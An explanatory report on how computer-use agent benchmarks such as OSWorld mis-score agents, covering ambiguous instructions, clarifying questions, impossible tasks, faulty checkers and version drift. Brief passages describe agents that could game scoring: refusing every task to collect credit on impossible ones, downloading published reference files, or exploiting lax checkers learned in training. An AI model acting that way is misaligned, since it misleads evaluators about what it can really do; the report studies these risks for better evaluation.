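A more direct test is to rewrite the instructions and see whether scores rise. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, did this for OSWorld. They used each task's checker to make the conditions for success explicit, while trying not to make the task trivial. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions but allowed up to five retries after a failure, with or without feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table shows the average success rate over three runs:

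| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Clarifying the instruction added 3 to 10 percentage points. Feedback added 4 to 10 points beyond what the retries achieved by themselves.

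These gains measure the gap between what the instruction says and what the checker tests, which is not quite the same as ambiguity. If a checker requires a setting that no user would think to mention, the rewritten instruction includes it, and the score rises even though the original request was clear.

### Four ways to handle an unclear request

A benchmark's developers can do four things with a task like the text-box one:

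| Response | Effect on realism | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the instruction | Lower, because few users write so precisely | Clear, with one right answer |
| Accept several answers | Unchanged | Fair if the author lists the reasonable readings, lenient if the list is too long |
| Let the agent ask | Higher, because a colleague could ask | Depends on the answers the agent gets |
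| Drop the task | Lower, because a common kind of request disappears | None, so none can be wrong |

The easiest way to fix an unclear request is to make the instruction more specific. The instruction could say "align the text in the top text box", but the task would no longer test whether the agent knows what people usually mean by "align".

Accepting several answers works when the task's author can list them. This request has at least four readings: align the text in the top box, align the text in every box of the group, move the top box, or move the whole group. The checker should also require the agent to follow the same reading throughout. Even then, it would pass an agent that moved the boxes when the user wanted the text aligned.

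Some instructions are so unclear that there is little choice but to drop the task. In one OSWorld task, the user wants to know which films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" are missing from a spreadsheet, but Epoch AI couldn't find a list that clearly matched this description. Dropping every such task would leave a benchmark of unusually well-specified requests, and agents would probably do better on it than they do for real users.

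*OSWorld 2.0* combines these methods. When a task has a limited set of acceptable results, the developers use flexible checks or a model judge. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or remove the task. In a few tasks, the agent is supposed to ask for clarification.

### A user who answers only when asked

The simulated user in *OSWorld 2.0* is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which receives a limited set of facts about the task. It replies only when the agent sends a question through a command called `ASK_USER`, and it should base its answer only on those facts.

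This limit matters because a model playing a user can easily invent details. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents with simulated users of different personas, 78% of the users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. If an agent fails after following a false answer, the result is a poor measure of the agent's ability.

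XLANG Lab tested its simulated user by preparing 20 intermediate states for each of 20 tasks and having people check whether the answers were reasonable. They judged all of Sonnet 4.6's answers reasonable, and 95.83% of Claude Opus 4.6's. One answer per state would give 400 answers per model, but no whole number out of 400 gives 95.83%. The test may have been smaller than the paper states, since 115 out of 120 does give 95.83%, and 120 answers would mean 20 states for each of six tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* also labels six tasks as requiring the agent to ask.

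One of those six is the visa application in which Opus 4.7 lost points because of a faulty checker. The student's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme requires $18,000. Opus 4.7 filled in all nine questionnaires, stopped before the final signature and asked for a new certificate. When one arrived, Opus 4.7 noticed that the file was in a hidden folder under a random name and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one. It asked about that too. The odd location may just be how the simulation delivers files, but it was sensible to question the document. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking for the missing evidence.

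Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed one of the six tasks, with partial scores of 52.0%, 51.9% and 43.1%. *OSWorld 2.0* interprets the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as a sign that Opus 4.7 is better at knowing when to ask. Six tasks are too few to establish that, especially because much of the score in a long task can depend on work other than asking.

### What agents do instead of asking

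Newer models also rarely ask clarifying questions. The users in *PersonaCUABench* left out requirements mostly when they wanted information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of the runs on such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in at most 5%.

Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. On the same task, runs with a question scored higher than runs without one for four models and lower for five.

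When a checker looks only at the final state, an agent that guesses correctly gets full credit without asking a question. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents images from the user's point of view while they work on a website, and 28 of its tasks are meant to require a question. A model listed as Terra passed 23 of them. A review of those 23 runs found that in 20, Terra chose an item while at least two plausible candidates remained. In only one had it received an answer that settled the choice. Gemini guessed in this way in 18 of its 21 passes, and Doubao in 17 of its 20.

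Terra's guesses were also much better than chance. It failed only five of the 28 tasks, so it guessed right at least 80% of the time. The item the user wanted was probably often the most obvious one. If so, clarifying questions were less necessary than intended.

Guessing can also fail completely. *AmbiBench* (2026) tests phone agents with instructions at four levels of clarity. AutoGLM, which can't ask questions, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones. The contrast with Terra suggests that an agent's success at guessing depends heavily on whether the intention the task's author had in mind is the obvious one or an arbitrary one.

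*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8 when the context is unclear. These estimates rely on comparisons with fully specified versions of the tasks, so real conversations could help less.

### Inferring the edit from the document

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to ask because the document already contains the answer. If a user adds a heading and wants it formatted properly, the other headings show how. Ding and colleagues built WordInferBench to test whether agents can work this out.

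The researchers started with real Word documents from the web. In each one, they picked an object, such as a table or a header, that had the same formatting as at least one other object of its type. They reset the chosen object's formatting to the defaults and kept the original document as the reference. The agent has to restore the formatting. There are 280 of these tasks, covering 13 types of object and 81 attributes, from font size to the angle of a shadow. Each task comes in three wordings:

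- Descriptive: the instruction lists every change, such as setting a picture's brightness to 0.85.
- Referential: the instruction names another object to match, such as the picture on page 3.
- Inferential: the instruction names only the object to fix, and the agent has to find out what it should look like.

An agent passes if every attribute that needed changing is right. These are the pass rates:

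| System | Descriptive | Referential | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Kimi CLI (Kimi K2.6) | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% |
| Humans | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

All six systems did worst with the inferential wording. Four did best when the instruction named an object to match, perhaps because a program can copy formatting more easily than it can translate a long description into the right settings. The pass rates do not include the separate preservation check, which GPT-5.5 failed on 30% of the inferential tasks.

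Finding the right object to copy is difficult. The median document has 11.5 objects of the relevant type, and typically about four in five of them are formatted differently from the one the agent should restore. Choosing the nearest object of the same type would be right 50.6% of the time. When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to pick an object to copy, without editing anything, it was right 81.2% of the time.

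That doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's low score. If choosing the object were the only extra difficulty, and independent of the rest, GPT-5.5 should pass about 35% of the inferential tasks (81.2% of the 43.6% it passed with the referential wording), but it passed 25.7%. One possible reason is that the test prompt included an explicit instruction to look for an example, whereas the inferential instruction is only to review the document.

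### Whether there is only one right answer

The matching object guarantees that the agent can find the original formatting somewhere in the document, but other formatting may also be sensible. For example, a document may have two table styles that would both look fine in the same place.

Ding and colleagues therefore had nine people check the tasks, with three assigned to each wording of a task. Each person made the edit before seeing the reference, then rated how clear the instruction was, how correct the reference was, and how closely their own result matched it. The researchers removed a task if all three people checking any one wording found the same kind of problem, and reviewed split decisions themselves. This left 280 of the 312 candidate tasks.

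Making the edit first is a good safeguard, because an answer can seem obvious once someone has seen it. But the rule for removal is lenient, and people passed only 34.0% of the inferential tasks. Most of those failures probably had little to do with ambiguity, since people passed only 50.0% even when the instruction listed every change. They mainly overlooked attributes. With the inferential wording, they got 70.1% of the attributes right on average, compared with 59.3% for Opus 4.6, the best agent. They therefore seem to have understood what the document called for at least as well as it did.

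The drop from 50.0% to 34.0% is harder to interpret. It may reflect the work of finding an example to copy, or some tasks may still have more than one reasonable answer. Counting how often the three people in a group independently chose the same formatting, and how often their shared choice differed from the reference, would help separate these explanations.

### Requests that nobody can carry out

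About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, usually because the program lacks the feature the user wants. An agent gets full credit if it ends the run by declaring the task infeasible, and it doesn't have to explain why. In one version of the test prompt, the word "failed" is enough. An agent that gives up because it got lost in the menus therefore scores the same on these tasks as one that established that the feature doesn't exist.

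An agent that refused every task would be right on all 30 impossible ones and score 30/369, or 8.1%. That was a serious flaw in 2024, when the best agents completed about 12% of the benchmark. For today's agents, it matters more that never refusing limits the score to 91.9%.

Agents that behave very differently can also get the same overall score. An agent that correctly refuses all 30 impossible tasks but wrongly refuses 30 others gets no net benefit from its caution. Benchmarks would do better to report both the share of impossible tasks that the agent refuses and the share of possible tasks that it wrongly refuses. An agent that always refuses would then be easy to identify, because it would have 100% on both.

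*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to create impossible tasks from solvable ones. Several agents attempt a task with a fixed set of tools, and the researchers then remove the tools that every successful run used. Because the request doesn't change, an agent can't spot the impossible version from its wording. However, the task may still be possible by a route that none of those agents found, and an agent that completes it that way could get no credit.

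The same thing can happen in office software when an agent can write code, since ten lines of Python may replace a feature the program lacks. Whether the agent should refuse then depends on whether the user cares about using that program or only about the result, so a request that seems impossible may only be unclear.

### Whether a good guess should count

The Universal Verifier, Microsoft's model judge for web tasks, has a rule for requests that leave out necessary information. If the agent asks for the missing information and does nothing else wrong, Rosset and colleagues count the run as a success. If the agent makes an assumption instead, the run fails when the result doesn't match what the user meant, so a correct guess can pass.

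This rule gives agents a reason to ask, but the judge has to decide when a question was necessary. If it is too lenient, an agent can pass by asking about things it could have looked up. The judge also has to identify what the user meant. Rosset and colleagues instruct it to focus on the user's primary intent. For example, someone who wants a restaurant table would normally accept a different booking site. That standard doesn't help with the text-box task, because both readings of "align" concern the primary intent.

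There is a reasonable case for rewarding good guesses, because people often give vague instructions and an assistant that asked about every detail would be tiresome. Epoch AI accepts this but argues that interpreting a request is a separate skill from operating software. An agent may know how to align text and how to move a box, and still fail because it chose the wrong action. Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often interpretation seemed to be by far the hardest part of a task.

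The right view depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing an assistant probably wants good guesses to count, at least where a mistake is easy to undo. A wrong guess about alignment takes a few seconds to fix, but sending a contract to the wrong client may be impossible to reverse, so the agent should ask first. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model is better at using Word needs instructions that leave little to interpret.

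WordInferBench tests agents with both descriptive and inferential wordings of the same tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% with the descriptive wording, which mostly measures its ability to make a specified edit. Its 40.7% with the inferential wording is closer to what someone with a vague request would get. A benchmark that uses only one wording can't show how much of an agent's failure comes from misreading the request and how much comes from making the edit incorrectly.

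## How often published verdicts are wrong

An agent can carry out a request correctly and still get a score of zero. Three groups have looked for wrong verdicts and faulty tasks on OSWorld, the original benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Their work gives figures of about 10%, 17.5% and 14%, each a share of something different, so they are not estimates of a single error rate.

### Reading every task

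Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark's tasks in 2025, after its main revision. One reviewer classified all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and a second independently assessed a random sample. The published percentages count only classifications on which both reviewers agreed. About 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate that Epoch AI considers normal for AI benchmarks.

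Some of the errors were wrong reference answers. In one task, the agent has to fill the empty cells in a table with the average and then find the "medium price". The reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

Some checkers were too strict. In one task, the user wants to see cars available at Boston's Logan airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the checker requires a pick-up and return time of 12PM, which the user never mentioned.

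Other checkers were too lax. In one spreadsheet task, the user complains that the cells are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet opens at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that zoomed out to an unreadable 10% would pass.

In a few tasks, the user doesn't ask for any action. One user explains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" The natural response is advice, but the benchmark requires the agent to change something.

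Reading the tasks can reveal faults that no agent has run into yet, but not how many verdicts those faults change, because that depends on what agents do. For example, an agent that leaves a car-hire site's default time at noon would pass the strict task despite its fault. A reader can also miss a weakness that becomes obvious only when an agent takes an unexpected route.

### Re-judging recorded failures

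In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether the agent had really failed in 150 public runs that had scored zero. Three agents produced the 57 runs on OSWorld, and the other 93 came from four benchmarks of web and business software.

Each run got one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task, or unclear. A task counts as broken if nobody could have completed it in the agent's environment. The number of wrong verdicts is the sum of the first two error columns below.

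| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business records) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
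| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** | **15.3%** |

The causes differ between benchmarks. WebArena's checkers rejected correct answers because the text didn't match, while AssistantBench's agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. On OSWorld, the checkers mostly missed valid alternative solutions. One OSWorld task requires the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. This is the only broken OSWorld task the paper describes, so the two broken runs may be two agents' attempts at it.

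The audit found no wrong verdicts in WorkArena, which may be because its checkers read specific fields in a database. But it covered only 24 WorkArena runs, so the true share of wrong verdicts there could be as high as about 14%. The samples are small throughout, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 10–22% for all five benchmarks together and about 10–29% for OSWorld alone.

The audit's sample contained only runs recorded as failures, so it can't detect false positives. It also can't give a false-negative rate, which requires knowing how many tasks the agents completed in total.

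### Checking all of one agent's runs

Cui and colleagues needed accurate verdicts to test VAGEN, their judge that inspects the machine. So they had people review Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on OSWorld-Verified, the version of OSWorld that XLANG Lab released in July 2025.

The scripts gave Sonnet 4.5 a success rate of 55.9% on 361 tasks, which is about 202 passes and 159 failures. Reviewers checked every pass and found no false positives. Two researchers then examined the failures, and one found 37 false negatives while the other found 35, with 34 in common. Where they disagreed, the script's verdict stood.

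Three examples show what went wrong:

- The user wanted Chrome's language changed to Korean. The agent did it with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the checker failed it.
- The agent had to identify a photo of China's Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checker accepted only a short list of names, including "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
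- The user wanted a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the checker looked only in column C.

The first two verdicts are clearly unfair. The third is debatable, because most people would expect a new column to be next to the others, and a gap can interfere with sorting. Cui and colleagues blame an ambiguous instruction. If the reviewers had been stricter about cases like this, the count would be somewhat lower.

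### Three percentages from the same 34 runs

The 34 false negatives give three different percentages, depending on the denominator. The scripts passed 202 tasks and wrongly failed another 34, so the agent completed about 236.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many points did the errors take off the score? | 34 of 361 tasks | 9.4 |
| What share of the recorded failures was wrong? | 34 of 159 failures | 21% |
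| What share of completed tasks did the checkers reject? | 34 of 236 completed tasks | 14% |

Only the last is the false-negative rate. With the 34 verdicts corrected, Sonnet 4.5's score rises from 55.9% to about 65%.

Dong and colleagues' eight false negatives are 14% of their OSWorld failures, so the number to compare them with is 21%, not the other 14%. Their sample is small enough that 14% and 21% are compatible. The 9.4 points are close to Epoch AI's 10%, but Epoch AI counted faulty tasks, including ones with lax checkers that could raise a score. Its figure isn't a rate of wrong verdicts, because a faulty task can still produce a correct verdict and wrong verdicts can also come from tasks that look sound.

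### How much the reviewers agreed

The reviewers in these audits can also be wrong. In Dong and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 runs without access to the other's labels. They agreed on 92.7% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's κ of 0.71.

Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs. These were all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The two groups agreed on 85.6% of the verdicts (κ = 0.59). Agreement between people and models was much weaker (κ = 0.19 to 0.32), partly because the runs were chosen to include every case the models disagreed on.

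The result depends a lot on the reviewer. On those 104 runs, Claude marked 7.7% of the recorded failures as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5%, and the other human group marked 20.2%. No person reviewed the remaining 46 runs, so their labels are based on the two models' agreement.

Cui and colleagues report 89.5% agreement between their two reviewers, meaning that both flagged 34 of the 38 runs that at least one flagged. The corresponding κ is roughly 0.93, since the reviewers disagreed on only four of about 159 failures. This is probably higher than 0.59 partly because the sample included every failure instead of concentrating on disputed ones.

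The verdicts also depend on what evidence the models are given. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and left only the text of each run, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, Claude found 6 instead of 10, and their κ fell to 0.60. An audit of text logs alone would therefore miss many of the checker's mistakes.

Screenshots can cause the opposite error by making an unsaved edit look finished. The reviewers in this audit worked from the records of the runs, not from the final files, so some of the eight OSWorld false negatives could be real failures. Opening the saved files would settle those cases, but the benchmark's maintainers would have to publish the files along with the trajectories.

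### Lax checkers without false positives

Cui and colleagues found no false positives, but Epoch AI found checkers that would accept bad work. Both findings can be true, because a lax checker gives a wrong verdict only when an agent makes a mistake the checker can't detect. For example, one checker correctly passes an agent that zooms out from 260% to 150%. It would also pass an agent that zoomed out to 10%, but Sonnet 4.5 may never have done that.

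The human review found no false positives among the roughly 125 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 actually failed. This is good evidence that false positives were rare for this agent, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the checkers wrongly passed 2.4% of failed attempts, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives among 125 of them.

Another agent could have a higher rate. The risk is greatest for an agent trained with these checkers or similar ones, because training rewards whatever passes. Such an agent may learn to zoom out as far as possible if that is the quickest way to pass. The result also doesn't extend to other benchmarks, such as WordEval, whose checker passed five of the 91 Word documents that people judged to be failures.

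### Why more of the failures are wrong as agents improve

With *p*, *m* and *f* again standing for the true completion rate, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, the share of recorded failures that are wrong is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

As *p* rises, there are more completed tasks to reject by mistake and fewer genuine failures. The table shows the effect per 100 tasks for a checker that rejects 10% of completed tasks and never passes a failed one:

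| Tasks truly completed | Reported score | Genuine failures | Completed tasks marked as failures | Share of recorded failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 80 | 2 | 2% |
| 50 | 45% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 80 | 72% | 20 | 8 | 29% |
| 95 | 85.5% | 5 | 9.5 | 66% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but almost all the failures a developer would study in the first row are the agent's. In the last row, two out of three failures are the checker's mistakes.

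Cui and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The scripts passed their weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on only 81 tasks. The paper doesn't give the number that people counted as complete, but the judges' precision and recall imply between 102 and 111. About 8–11% of the agent's recorded failures were therefore wrong, compared with 21% for Sonnet 4.5. The scripts were not stricter with Sonnet 4.5, since they rejected 14% of its completed tasks and about 21–27% of the weaker agent's.

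### Current scores on OSWorld-Verified

Agents have improved considerably since Sonnet 4.5. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the developers' own documents in June 2026:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model, so their equal scores count as one result. In September, *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reported scores from 78.7% to 86.1% for four models: Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The 86.1% is probably the score of Qwen or Gemini, since the other two scored lower than that in the June table. All of these scores are well above the human score of 72.4%.

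The range of 7.4 points is about 27 tasks, fewer than the 34 that the checkers wrongly marked as failed for Sonnet 4.5 alone. Most models probably lose points on some of the same tasks, so the ranking may be more reliable than this comparison suggests. A difference of one point, or about four tasks, is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The false-negative rate measured on Sonnet 4.5 can't apply to the newest models. If checkers rejected 14.4% of completed tasks, a perfect agent would score only 85.6%, and one model has already scored higher. Repairs to the checkers may have lowered the rate, or newer agents may more often choose the route that the checkers expect. Even a 5% rate would matter for an agent that scores 85%. If the checkers never pass a failed task, about 30% of that agent's recorded failures would be tasks it had completed.

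Developers have also started to switch from the original OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0. According to XLANG Lab, OpenAI used the new version to evaluate GPT-5.6, and Meta used it to evaluate Muse Spark 1.1. The switch makes sense because the original benchmark has few genuine failures left to compare.

### Code in place of the screen

A correct verdict can still mislead readers about what the agent is good at. Epoch AI found that 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, and that code can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A model could therefore gain many points by getting better at programming.

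For example, one task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in B1:E30 with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to see which spreadsheet is open, but a short Python script can do the rest. On the official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than those that use only the screen. Some agents run code even when their setup includes no tool for it. Epoch AI shows Claude Sonnet 4 doing this when it installs the Python libraries openpyxl and pandas to put contact details into a table.

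Using code isn't cheating, and a user who only wants the finished spreadsheet may not care how the agent made it. The method does matter to someone who needs an agent for a program that scripts can't control. The Korean-language task shows that an agent can also lose points for using code when the checker was designed for agents that use a menu.

### Changes to the tasks and the web

OSWorld's tasks have changed while developers have been comparing scores on them. Epoch AI says the July 2025 release updated most of the instructions and checkers, and found that another 10% of the instructions had changed since then. XLANG Lab, however, says the release mainly changed the checkers and, to keep scores comparable, edited instructions only when necessary.

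Either kind of change can raise a score without any improvement in the agent. If a repair makes ten impossible tasks possible, an agent that completes them gains almost three points. XLANG Lab therefore tells developers on its *OSWorld* page to compare results from the latest version only with each other. The optional Google Drive tasks also affect the score. An agent that passes 300 of the other tasks scores 83.1% without the Drive tasks, and 81.3% if it attempts them and fails.

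About 10% of tasks rely on live data from the internet, by Epoch AI's count, so they can change even when nobody edits them. In a task about finding a cheap hotel in New York, the checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign could make the task impossible to pass. Speedtest.net removed the CSV export that another task required.

Aggarwal and colleagues applied a stricter test. Three reviewers independently judged whether each of the 369 tasks required the agent to use a live public service, and only the 295 that all three agreed did not were kept. Of the rest, all three agreed that 67 did, and they disagreed about seven. A task that edits a local spreadsheet should be much more stable than one that searches for flights, so the office part of OSWorld is probably less affected.

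### Public answers

XLANG Lab also publishes the reference files on Hugging Face, and the virtual machines are connected to the internet, so an agent could find the benchmark online, download the finished document and save it in the right place. A checker that looks only at the final state would mark the task as complete.

Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done this, and rates the risk of contamination as medium. The answers could also reach a model through its training data, which would be harder to detect. Dong and colleagues recommend limiting the agent to an approved list of addresses if the task doesn't need the web. If it does, they recommend logging every source the agent retrieves, so that a reviewer can see whether it found the benchmark's files.

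### Step limits and test software

The number of steps an agent may take strongly affects its score. The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, run by the AI company Yutori, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps. Cui and colleagues gave it 50 steps and got 55.9%. Other differences between the two runs may explain part of the gap, but XLANG Lab found a similar effect with OpenAI's o3, whose score ranged from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on the step limit.

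The software that connects a model to the computer also affects its score. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 OSWorld tasks, both directly and inside the coding tool Codex. At low reasoning effort, it scored 61.8% directly and 75.6% in Codex. At medium effort, it did better directly, scoring 75.6% compared with 67.6% in Codex.

This software can also introduce errors. The same researchers sent 94 kinds of keyboard and mouse input to a test program through PyAutoGUI, the Python library that OSWorld's agents use. Eleven arrived incorrectly. A typed "<" came out as ">", and accented letters disappeared. If such an error changed a spreadsheet formula, the checker would be right to fail the workbook, but the model would not be at fault. In another case, the software for Gemini scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down.

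### The same LibreOffice tasks, run repeatedly

Aggarwal and colleagues chose those 50 tasks to reproduce the ranking of agents on their set of 295. The paper lists the tasks by identifier, and they include 22 from LibreOffice (ten Calc, seven Impress and five Writer) and five from Thunderbird. The researchers used OSWorld's own checkers without auditing them, so a task's inclusion doesn't mean its checker is sound. The list includes the Chrome language task whose checker rejected Sonnet 4.5's solution.

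In one Calc task, the agent has to clean up a column of movie titles. GPT-6 Astra got full credit in all five runs, but used different methods. In one run, it entered separate formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds. In another, it filled the range C2:C29 with a single formula and took 40 seconds. The checker evidently accepts different methods, at least when the resulting cells are the same.

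The failures were just as consistent. Over five runs at low effort, Astra got full credit every time on 42 of the 50 tasks, four times on two tasks, and never on the other six. Astra at its highest effort, Claude Opus 5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored 91.6%. Such different models may have the same score because they fail the same tasks, either because those tasks are unusually hard or because the tasks are flawed.

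The paper doesn't identify the six tasks or explain the failures. At least one of the tasks can be completed, because Astra got full credit on 44 different tasks in the original five runs and 45 when the researchers repeated the runs with faster screen updates. Someone should inspect the others by hand. A checker that always makes the same mistake produces stable scores, so repeating the runs can't reveal the mistake.

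### What the maintainers fixed

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it. Over the next 15 months, it collected about 300 reports of problems from AI companies and other users. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs that became OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes far more human work than it had expected.

Many of the repairs made the checkers accept more correct solutions. In one Writer task, the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once changes the empty line too, while formatting them one at a time doesn't, and both results should pass. Other checkers now ignore a missing "$" in a currency cell, allow small differences in colour, or give partial credit for a nearly correct document.

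The team also made the setup more reliable. In one task, the agent has to paste a picture at the cursor, which the setup script places on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If Writer hadn't finished loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else, so the script now waits for the program to open. They also installed fonts whose absence had altered the formatting of documents and slides, and replaced some websites that blocked automated visitors.

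Accepting more solutions doesn't seem to have let much more bad work through. The human review of Sonnet 4.5's runs, which used the repaired version, found no false positives. It did find 34 false negatives, so the checkers were still too strict.

The repairs don't help if developers run different versions. XLANG Lab found that people who discovered a faulty task had little reason to report it, and that some changed tasks to get higher scores. It now offers to run agents on its own servers and publishes the trajectories from those runs. To get a score on the verified leaderboard, a developer normally has to let XLANG Lab run the agent and disclose its code, but the model can stay private.

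### Auditing the failures that remain

Dong and colleagues recommend that developers attempt a sample of the tasks before release, to confirm that they are possible in the environment agents will use. Tasks, software and checkers should share a version number, so that nobody compares scores from different combinations. Each checker should test exactly what the instruction requires. Its developers should try it on alternative correct results as well as wrong ones, and publish its false-negative rate.

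They also want benchmarks to release complete trajectories, including screenshots, and to report why each agent failed. Among the 122 genuine failures in their audit, 39% came from ignoring feedback or not checking the work, 35% from planning errors, and only 14% from errors in carrying out the plan, such as clicking in the wrong place. In 36 runs, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page showed "No Results". A script could easily flag such runs by looking for repeated actions and identical screenshots, although a slow page can produce the same pattern.

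XLANG Lab's own advice is to monitor tasks continuously, replace unstable websites with simulated ones, and budget much more time for maintenance.

Checking recorded failures gets easier as scores rise, because there are fewer of them. An agent that scores 85% on 361 tasks has only about 54, so two people could review them all for each new leading model. Passes need checking too, but a random sample would be enough to detect a serious problem. If reviewers examined 60 passes and found none that should have failed, they could be reasonably confident that fewer than 5% of all passes were wrong.
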